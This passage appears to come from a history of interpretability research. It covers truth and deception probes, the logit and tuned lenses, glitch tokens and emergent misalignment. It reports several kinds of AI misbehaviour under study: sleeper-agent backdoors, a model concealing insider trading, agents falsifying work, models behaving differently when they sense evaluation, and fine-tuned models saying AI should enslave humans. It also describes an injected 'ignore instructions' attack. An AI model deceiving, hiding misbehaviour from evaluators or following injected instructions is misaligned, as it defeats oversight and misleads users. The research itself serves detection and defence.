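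The paper also reports a separate direction for correct answers. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% when the team scored them by the answer they gave the highest probability, and 57–61% when the team read the answer from the activations. Zou and colleagues attributed much of the gap to dishonesty. But asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words gave 47%, which closes about half the gap, so part of the gap probably comes from how the benchmark asks the question.

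Their largest gain from changing activations, 18.1 points on the 13-billion-parameter model, came from a vector they computed separately for each input. A fixed vector raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.0% to 34.1%. Li and colleagues had raised Alpaca's score from 27.8% to 31.9% on the same kind of test.

### The truth of simple statements

On 10 October, eight days after Zou's team posted, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) addressed the objection that earlier probes might be detecting something that only correlates with truth. Samuel Marks was at Northeastern University and Max Tegmark at MIT. They used simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and included negated ones. Negation separates truth from probability, because a model may assign a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though the resulting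 statement is false.

They first looked for where the model stores its judgement of whether a statement is true. They ran the model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement helped change the model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", so they took their directions from there.

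In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the smaller model, the direction separating true from false statements was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in the larger model it was the same for both.

Marks and Tegmark then tried to make the model label false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means that the change had no effect and 1 means that the model accepted the false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction found from statements about cities scored 0.77 with difference of means and 0.13 with logistic regression. But a direction found from probable and improbable nonfactual text scored 0.70. They couldn't explain why, and the result weakens the claim that a large effect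 shows that a direction represents truth.

### Negation needs a second dimension

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such failures in *Truth is Universal* (3 July 2024) with two directions, one for truth in general and one whose sign flips when a statement is negated.

Suppose the general direction is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 2). Ordinary true statements are then at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), while negated true statements are at (1, −2) and negated false ones at (−1, 2). The difference of means for ordinary statements is (2, 4). Its dot product with a negated true statement is 2 − 8 = −6 and with a negated false one is 6, so it misclassifies both. If the training data include ordinary and negated statements in equal numbers, the second direction cancels, leaving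 (2, 0), which classifies all four kinds correctly.

The 2023 papers already contained parts of this explanation. Li and colleagues found that a second probe at right angles to the first still did better than chance, and concluded that truth occupies more than one direction. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe might detect "close association" rather than truth, since Paris and France are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

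Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues raise a more basic objection in the title of a 2026 paper, which *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) cites. They argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether a statement is true.

### From truth to deception

Safety researchers mostly want to catch a model that is deceiving someone. On 23 April 2024, Anthropic published a study of "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. The researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, subtracted the activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes", and used the difference as a probe. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, was above 99%. The bad behaviour may have been unusually easy to detect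 because Anthropic had built it in. The first author, Monte MacDiarmid, also co-wrote Turner's steering paper.

On 5 February 2025, Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, reported testing a probe on more natural deception, including a scenario in which a model conceals insider trading. One of the probe's training sets followed Zou's contrast between honest and dishonest instructions. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats. The researchers still thought this was not good enough for a robust defence.

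Results from 2026 are weaker. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of agents that use tools, a probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, and 18.9% at 1%. AUROC can be high despite this because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be useful. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed what Gemini had done. The test can therefore show whether GLM represents a transcript as deceptive, but not what Gemini represented when it acted.

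A probe's performance depends heavily on how it is trained. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain contrasting examples fail after trivial changes of style, and that adding four styles to the training data fixes much of this. It also reports that probes built as in *Representation Engineering* detect that a model is operating under deceptive instructions, whether or not it succeeds in deceiving. Such probes could help monitor intent, but that is different from detecting lies.

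*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. However, the researchers chose the best probe for each kind after seeing the results.

Labs run probes on production models. *Telling FIBS* describes systems from 2026 that handle long texts or combine activations from several layers. Google DeepMind developed its probes for Gemini to catch misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic uses probes as part of its defence against jailbreaks. Neither lab presented these systems as lie detectors. It is much easier to label a dangerous request than to establish whether a model believes its own answer.

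### Which results are the same?

| Work | First public | What the researchers measured or changed | Source of the classifier or vector | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | 26 April 2023 | Truth of a statement | Neural network trained on labels | 71–83% accuracy on unseen topics |
| Turner and colleagues | 13 May 2023 | Topic and sentiment of the output | Difference between two prompts | Talk of weddings from about 2% to over 90% |
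| Li and colleagues | 6 June 2023 | Tendency to answer truthfully | Difference of means, at heads chosen by probes | 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA |
| Zou and colleagues | 2 October 2023 | Honesty under instruction, and correct answers | Principal components of paired differences | Over 90% on instructed honesty |
| Marks and Tegmark | 10 October 2023 | Truth of simple statements | Difference of means | Over 95% on an unrelated topic |
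| Rimsky and colleagues | 9 December 2023 | Behaviours such as hallucination and refusal | Average difference over many pairs | Steered Llama 2 Chat on a range of behaviours |

The two papers closest in time, eight days apart, are among the least alike. Marks and Tegmark limited "truth" to factual statements and left out deception and obedience to an instruction to answer falsely. Zou's honesty direction came from that kind of instruction. The difference matters in practice, because later work found that probes built this way detect the prompt. The papers were too close together for either to have led to the other, but they can't be a multiple discovery if their central claims differ.

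Azaria and Mitchell's result is closer to Marks and Tegmark's, because both concern the truth of statements. Marks and Tegmark made the stronger claim that truth has a direction that carries over to new topics and affects the model's output. They also reused one of Azaria and Mitchell's datasets and set out to fix a known failure of the earlier classifier, so their work built on that result and was not an independent discovery.

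Li's team and Marks and Tegmark both found that the difference of means changes a model's answers more than a trained probe does, and their papers appeared 126 days apart. But Marks and Tegmark presented their work as going beyond Li's, and the acknowledgements show that the two groups were in contact. Li's team thanked Marks, and Marks and Tegmark thanked Oam Patel, Li's co-first author.

Burns's method also influenced all four groups. Li's team thanked Burns and tested his direction against theirs, and Azaria and Mitchell explained why they thought his method was impractical. Zou's team had closer ties to Burns than the citations suggest, because Zou and four of his co-authors, Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart, Mantas Mazeika and Dawn Song, had written a 2020 paper with Burns and Steinhardt on testing language models.

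The steering method is the best candidate for a parallel discovery. In a revision of their paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that Li's team had developed a similar method independently, and their table of earlier work puts the two methods in the same cell. The forum post by Turner's team came out 24 days before Li's paper, which was probably too little time for Li's team to read it and then do all its experiments. Li's paper cites the post, but the team has revised the paper since June, so the citation doesn't show when they learned of the post. The match is partial, because Turner's team claimed that simple differences steer a model in general, while Li's team claimed that they make it more truthful. Both teams also cite Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who steered a language model with added vectors in 2022 but needed a separate optimisation to find each one.

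## The logit lens: from a pseudonymous post to a standard tool

Unlike Turner's steering method, which began as a forum post and was later published as a paper, the logit lens never became a paper. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist posted it on LessWrong in August 2020 as an observation about GPT-2, with plots and a notebook of code. The method shows a language model's provisional prediction of the next word after any of its layers, and interpretability researchers now use it routinely. Academics published closely related methods both before and after the post, and at least one later team did not cite it.

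### Reading the middle layers

A transformer normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final residual-stream vector. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to the vectors in between as well. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding, the tokens' scores are

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The model itself applies LayerNorm, a rescaling step, before its unembedding, which produces scores called logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The logit lens needs no training.

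Suppose a model has a three-word vocabulary and a stream of two numbers, and ignore the rescaling. The unembedding has the direction (1, 0) for "mat", (0, 1) for "roof" and (−1, −1) for "of". The model reads "The cat sat on the", and each of its three layers adds a vector to the stream:

| After | Vector added | Stream | mat | roof | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (0, −0.5) | 31% | 19% | 51% |
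| Layer 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1.5) | 37% | 62% | 1% |
| Layer 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 1.5) | 62% | 38% | under 1% |
| Layer 3 | (2, −0.5) | (4, 1) | 95% | 5% | under 1% |

Only the last row is the model's output. The rows above it show an ungrammatical guess, then a sensible one, then the final answer with less confidence.

nostalgebraist saw much the same progression in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right kind, and by the middle of the network the final answer was usually among the top candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate guess was "oreceptor" and the final one was "oregressive".

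The middle layers almost never looked like the input, which surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual change from input to output. Gurkenglas objected in the comments that the measure behind this claim wasn't a true distance and could mislead. nostalgebraist added plots that measured from the input instead, and the jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller.

### Why it works

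Nothing in training requires the middle vectors to be meaningful when decoded with the final matrix. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the lens would show nonsense.

The post offers two reasons why directions mostly keep their meaning from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction's meaning stays the same unless some layer changes it. Weight decay also favors spreading a change over many layers, because the penalty grows with the square of the weights. Ten steps of size 1 add up to a penalty of 10, compared with 100 for a single step of size 10.

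Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also split a word's final score into what each layer contributed. In the example, "mat" gets 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and "roof" gets −0.5 + 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1. Layer 1 gave "roof" the higher score, and layer 3 did most to reverse that. This method, called direct logit attribution, is exact in a real model only if researchers treat the rescaling as fixed for that input. On 17 May 2021 nostalgebraist linked to a notebook that explored the contributions of attention and MLP layers separately, some months before Elhage and Nanda's paper gave the field its standard account of the residual stream. By July 2023 Tom Lieberum, who had worked on grokking with Nanda before joining Google DeepMind, was using logit attribution on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

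### Where it fails

Suppose layer 2 of the toy model stored its result rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1.5, 2) instead of (2, 1.5), and layer 3 rotated it back. The model's output would be the same, but the lens would assign "roof" a probability of 90% after layer 2.

Something like this seems to happen in some model families. nostalgebraist reported in 2021 that the lens failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI, and that a variant that kept the last layer in place helped only partly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for one GPT-Neo model before layer 21. They also found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top guess was often just the input token.

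They also found that the lens is biased even where its output looks sensible. Averaged over a lot of text, it consistently gives some words more probability than the model's final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the mismatch was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the mismatch between the outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size was 0.0068 bits.

This undermines a natural reading of the plots as a record of what the model "believes" after each step. Nostalgebraist used that word, also in quotation marks. An observer shouldn't be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move, but anyone who knows which words the lens overrates at layer 10 can predict how the supposed belief will change by the end.

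### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, published their repair on 14 March 2023. They inserted a learned matrix and a learned constant vector before the unembedding, one pair for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the rotated toy model, $A_2$ would undo the quarter turn. The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the remaining layers add on average, which the plain lens treats as zero. The team trained each pair to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next word, training is unlikely to teach the lens facts that the model itself doesn't use.

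On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as one trained on Vicuna. Training a full set of lenses took under an hour on one machine with eight graphics cards.

A lens trained to match the model's final output could read a prediction into a middle layer before the model has computed it. The team tested for this by finding the directions that most affected the lens and erasing them from the model's residual stream. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This shows that the lens relies on information the model uses, though it doesn't rule out the problem.

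They then tried to detect anomalous prompts. They gave Pythia-12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a line telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every answer at every layer, and they fitted standard outlier detectors to only the normal prompts. On five tasks, the better detector separated attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00). On the other four, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.81.

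The paper's abstract reports high accuracy for the lens, but its table shows that a simpler baseline, which measures how unusual the activations are at one middle layer, also scored 1.00 on those five tasks. The baseline beat the lens on two of the others and lost clearly on only one. The lens also did best where the attack had worked best. On four of the five tasks where the lens scored 1.00, the attack had cut the model's accuracy to 6.5% or less.

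### Other routes to the same tools

*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020), from National Taiwan University, appeared in January 2020, seven months before the post. It applied BERT's output layer to each of the model's middle layers, with no extra training. BERT learns to fill in blanks, so its output at each position predicts the word there rather than the next word. The method recovered more than 80% of the input tokens at most layers of most models. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post later wrote that the paper "invents essentially the same technique" and suggested citing both.

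Four months after the post, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, multiplied the vectors that an MLP layer can add to the stream by the output matrix. They called it naïve to assume that all layers share one space. In a 16-layer model, they checked whether the top-scoring word for each vector matched the word that followed the text that most activated its neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

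In March 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, read next-word probabilities from the residual stream at any layer. This step is the logit lens, but they cited the 2020 MLP paper for it, which also had Mor Geva as first author. They also used the additivity behind direct logit attribution. By increasing the weight of ten vectors, they cut toxic text from GPT-2 by almost half. That September, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to all of a transformer's weights, including those in its attention layers.

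The closest match to the tuned lens came out in the same month. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix for each layer by ordinary linear regression, so that $A_\ell h_\ell$ came as close as possible to the final vector:

$$\min_{A_\ell} \sum \|A_\ell h_\ell - h_L\|^2$$

These maps had no constant term and were trained to match the final vector instead of the final probabilities, which takes much less computing. In a 48-layer GPT-2, the learned map's top guess matched the model's final answer more often than the direct reading's did, by more than 20 percentage points at nearly every layer. The practical aim was to speed up the model by letting it stop once a middle layer is confident. At 95% agreement with the final answer, the learned map saved 3.3 of 24 layers, compared with 1.4 for the direct reading.

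### What the labs did with it

Researchers at Google, including Geva and Avi Caciularu, who had led the 2022 work on MLP layers, published *Patchscopes* in January 2024. A researcher using a Patchscope takes an activation vector from one prompt, at a chosen position and layer, and inserts it into a run of a model on a second prompt, at another position and layer. The logit lens is the special case where the two prompts are the same and the vector goes straight to the last layer. With a different second prompt, such as one that asks the model to repeat or describe something, the model puts the vector's content into words. The team listed the logit lens among the earlier methods that fit the scheme, but said that showing this was not itself a contribution. They thought the scheme was useful because it showed which combinations nobody had tried.

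Anthropic's version came on 6 July 2026, along with a summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

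The matrix $J_\ell$ records how much a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final stream at the same position or any later one, $t'$. The team averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be exactly the logit lens. In the rotated toy model, $J_2$ would include the quarter turn back, as $A_2$ does. But a constant that later layers always add has no effect on a derivative, so the J-lens has no equivalent of the tuned lens's $b_\ell$.

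The J-lens average also includes later positions, so a high score means that the vector tends to make the model say a word at some point, not necessarily next. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model was being evaluated, and removing those representations could bring out hidden misbehaviour. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the method covers only concepts expressed as single tokens.

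Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-lens "can be understood as a principled refinement of the logit lens", which they say improves on it by correcting for the way representations change between layers. The formulas confirm this relation, but it doesn't show whether the team started from the logit lens or noticed the connection afterwards.

### How the post was cited

Other forum posts began linking to *interpreting GPT* within weeks and still do. One from 20 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's paper, is about the J-lens.

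Academic credit came more slowly and was less consistent. Dar and colleagues, writing 25 months after the post, used the idea of the residual stream. They said Elhage and Nanda's paper had popularised it, and added in a footnote that nostalgebraist had introduced it. The footnote, which may not be the first academic citation of the post, credits it in passing with the general picture and not with the lens. Belrose and colleagues gave full credit in March 2023, two and a half years after the post. They built on the logit lens by name, thanked nostalgebraist for discussions, and described Geva's and Dar's 2022 papers as uses of the lens.

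Yom Din and colleagues called the direct reading the "prevalent" practice and credited it to Geva's papers and a few others. Their keywords include "logitlens", but their references don't include the post. By then the name had spread further than the post itself. A teaching page by the Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, links to the post and calls it the first attempt to interpret the workings of a GPT-like model. But the page describes the post as anonymous, although it was published under the name nostalgebraist.

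### Priority without a paper

The post counts as publication by the standard set earlier for forum posts, since nostalgebraist stated the result and supplied code that let anyone check it. The claim that needs testing is narrower than the name "logit lens" suggests, because Kao's team had already applied a model's output layer to its middle layers. The post's author reported not having seen the observation elsewhere, so the operation was probably discovered independently twice, first by Kao's team and seven months later by nostalgebraist. But Kao's team recovered the input, whereas nostalgebraist found a prediction taking shape, which is what researchers have used the lens to study since.

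Comparing the gap between the post and Geva's 2020 paper with the time the work took doesn't help show whether the two were independent. The paper must have taken months, but the step it shares with the post is one matrix multiplication, which someone could have read about and added in an afternoon. The paper's main claim is about what MLP layers store, so even if the two were independent, they overlap only in part.

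The tuned lens and Yom Din's regression pass all three tests about as well as any pair in this history. Both teams proposed a learned map from each layer to the last in the same month, with different training methods and purposes. Each describes the other's work as simultaneous or concurrent. Neither team was at a frontier lab. Both were prompted by the direct reading, which they set out to improve and which one team traced to nostalgebraist and the other to Geva. If Geva's team had read nostalgebraist's post in 2020, both projects trace back to it.

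## Glitch tokens and emergent misalignment: anomalies found by outside researchers

Glitch tokens and emergent misalignment are anomalies in model behaviour, whereas the logit lens is a method for interpreting models. Outside researchers noticed both anomalies while studying something else. OpenAI owned the models and knew far more about them, but anyone with an account could prompt them, and later anyone could pay to fine-tune a copy.

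A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that the model can't handle. The model fails even when asked to repeat it, sometimes bizarrely. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code.

### How " SolidGoldMagikarp" turned up

In the winter of 2022–23 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, then MATS scholars, were looking for prompts that would make a language model most likely to produce a chosen output. Researchers had long used a similar method on image classifiers, adjusting a picture's pixels to maximize the probability the classifier gave to a label such as "goldfish". This is harder with text because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) instead adjusted the prompt's embeddings, keeping them close to those of real tokens.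 A commenter later pointed out that academics had done much the same in 2019.

The method relies on related tokens having similar embeddings. To check this, the pair sorted the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into clusters, and most of the clusters made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, the same few strings kept appearing, and none had anything to do with its cluster. Among them were "cloneembedreportprint", " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". (The opening space is part of the token.)

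These strings sat close to the average of all the embeddings, which explains why they kept turning up as the tokens nearest to cluster centres. A cluster's centre is an average of its tokens' embeddings, so it usually lies nearer the overall average than those tokens do, and the strange tokens were almost the only ones in that region. For example, suppose the overall average is at (0, 0) and a cluster contains two tokens, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its centre is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from each of them but only 0.67 from an unrelated token at (0.06, 0).

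The pair learned little from a web search, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute" and repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". For most of the others, its reply stopped after the opening quotation mark.

Rumbelow and Watkins then turned to an older GPT-3 model, which let them set the temperature to zero. When asked to repeat the strings, the model claimed not to have heard, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. One string produced "You are a banana." At temperature zero, a model should always choose its top-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same answer, but some prompts gave different answers on different runs. They guessed that several tokens had nearly equal scores, so rounding errors determined which one the model chose.

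To find the rest, they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and it failed on a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. They judged 241 of these "merely confused" and the other 133 "truly weird". In the first group, for example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" because that fragment hardly ever occurs alone. The pair had found the first of the "truly weird" tokens in mid-January and published on 5 February 2023.

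### Why the model can't repeat them

Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model, usually by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A long string gets its own token if it occurs often enough in the tokenizer's training text. The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary, which is why " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are both tokens.

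Several of the strings are usernames from a Reddit group whose members count upwards, one number per comment. One of them, davidjl123, had posted 163,477 times. Commenters reasoned that OpenAI had built its tokenizer on text that included such pages, then filtered them out of the training text because the comments were only numbers. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, posted on 14 February, traced other strings to a dress shop's code, to Minecraft logs and to the game Kerbal Space Program, which accounted for ten. Another group came from a Japanese mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons, and a commenter traced three of those to the game's joint promotion with an ice-cream chain.

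A model can't learn what to do with a token that never appears in its training data. If the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the embedding of an absent token changes only through weight decay. If weight decay shrinks each vector by a thousandth of a percent per step, an unused embedding keeps 37% of its starting length after 100,000 steps and 5% after 300,000. The embeddings of ordinary tokens also shrink, but training updates from the text counteract the shrinkage. In GPT-J, an open model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" ended up 0.06 from the average embedding, compared with 1.00 for a typical token.

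GPT-2 is different because it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, as Neel Nanda pointed out in a comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Every training step lowers the scores of the tokens that didn't come next, so the tokens that never come next all move in a similar direction. The strange tokens in the largest GPT-2 therefore don't simply stay near the centre of the embedding space. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found them about 3.3 from the average embedding, while a typical token is 1.8 away. They suspected that the models had started from different random values, but they didn't test this.

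The same post contains the best evidence that the tokens, rather than the oddness of the strings, cause the failures. Given three examples of the task, GPT-J repeated all 100 English words and all 100 random strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. The model receives a random string as several familiar tokens, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one unfamiliar token.

### Who had seen them before

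In December 2021 a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wrote notes on GPT-2's embedding matrix. The notes, which went online the following year, describe a crowded region of the embedding space, full of strings from machine-readable files, including several that Rumbelow and Watkins later listed. The researcher's best guess was that these strings were common in the text used to train the tokenizer but rare in GPT-2's training text, which is close to the accepted explanation.

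The researcher also gave one of the strings, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", to GPT-3, which continued it with plausible code from a shop's web page. That seemed to count against the guess, but GPT-3 only had to continue the text, so the test didn't show whether the model could repeat the string.

A Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), also preceded the MATS scholars' post. It named SolidGoldMagikarp as a favourite, credited the account @nabla_theta, and suggested trying to make GPT-3 repeat the token. A reply dated 2 February described using such tokens to match instruction-following models to their base models, because related models made the same mistake. At least two people outside the MATS project therefore knew about the behaviour three days before the post. They may have found it themselves or heard about it from the scholars, who had known for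 two weeks.

### A patch and a count

On 14 February, nine days after their post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT appeared, from its behaviour, to have been patched. The older GPT-3 models still gave strange answers. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, recorded GPT-4 turning that string into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

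Rumbelow and Watkins had found their tokens by a lucky route and a lot of prompting. In May 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo at Cohere, a company that trains its own language models, published a systematic method. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, start from the weights. If a model has separate matrices, they rank tokens by the length of their embeddings, since unused ones tend to be short. If it has a single matrix, they take some tokens that are certain to be unused, such as spare slots in the vocabulary, average their vectors to get $u$, and measure how far each token's vector $e$ points away from that average:

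$$C = 1 - \frac{e \cdot u}{\|e\|\,\|u\|}$$

A value near 0 suggests a glitch token. The researchers then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce any normal token. They count a token as a confirmed glitch token if its probability never reaches 1%.

They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training text is public. The measures correlated with how often each token occurred in that text, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When they ran the prompts on nearly the whole vocabulary, more than 90% of the failures were among the tokens already selected by the 2% cut.

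| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |

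Comparing Pythia with OLMo comes close to a controlled test of the accepted explanation. The two models use practically the same tokenizer, but only Pythia was trained on the text used to build it. OLMo has more than ten times as many confirmed glitch tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-J show the same pattern less strongly, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" passes the test in GPT-2 but fails it in GPT-J. Whether a token glitches therefore depends on the model's training data.

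The method usually flags many more tokens in models with large vocabularies, but it flags only 75 in Cohere's own Command R+. Some developers acted on the results. Google's Gemma team fixed an error that had made certain HTML tags unreachable after hearing from Land and Bartolo.

A LessWrong post of 25 January 2025 reported anomalous tokens in two newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and r1. That September another author examined the vocabulary of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, for clues about its training data. No one has published a count like Land and Bartolo's for the closed flagship models of 2026. An outsider could still ask such a model to repeat every token, as Rumbelow and Watkins did, but would need the model's weights to rank the tokens first.

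### Insecure code

On 24 February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which reported an anomaly that matters more for safety than glitch tokens do. Most of the eight authors worked at universities or non-profits, and the senior author, Owain Evans, led a small non-profit called Truthful AI. The team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges. In each, a user asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. Nothing else in the data was harmful.

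The team then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It sometimes answered open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, by saying that AI should enslave humans, and it gave bored users dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to eight questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The team had picked those eight as good examples, and the rate was about 6% on a broader set fixed in advance.

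Two of the controls narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. That model hardly ever gave misaligned answers, so the code alone can't be responsible. What the exchange implies about the assistant's intentions seems to matter. In the other, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when the marker was present, and to almost none when it was absent.

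Evans's group says it discovered emergent misalignment by accident. It had been studying whether fine-tuned models can describe habits that nobody has described to them, and it reported in a January 2025 paper that a model trained on insecure code would say that its code was insecure. The group found the broader misalignment when it asked such models further questions. Before publishing this finding, it showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results with the real ones mixed in, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

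### Explanations in June 2025

Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, working as MATS scholars with Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, posted two papers on 13 June 2025. (Edward Turner is not the Alexander Turner who worked on steering.) The first paper produced clearer examples of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure code had produced few misaligned answers, and about a third of all the model's answers made no sense. Turner and Soligo instead fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, nearly all of them coherent, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

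In the second paper they took the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers, the same calculation that gave the truth directions of 2023. Subtracting that direction from the activations suppressed the misaligned answers. Subtracting the same direction also worked in models they had fine-tuned on other datasets, which suggests that different kinds of bad advice cause much the same internal change.

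OpenAI published its explanation on 18 June and the full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, on 24 June. Its researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most informative one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless answers was enough to reverse the misalignment.

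On both accounts, fine-tuning strengthens something already present in the model. A single change of character lowers the loss on all 6,000 examples, so the model may learn it before it learns a rule that applies only to code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, report findings that fit this. From a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning, they could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. The shifts that fine-tuning caused on the training prompts also overlapped considerably with those on unrelated prompts. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned, although this is only weak evidence that no such model exists.

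### Which of these are multiples

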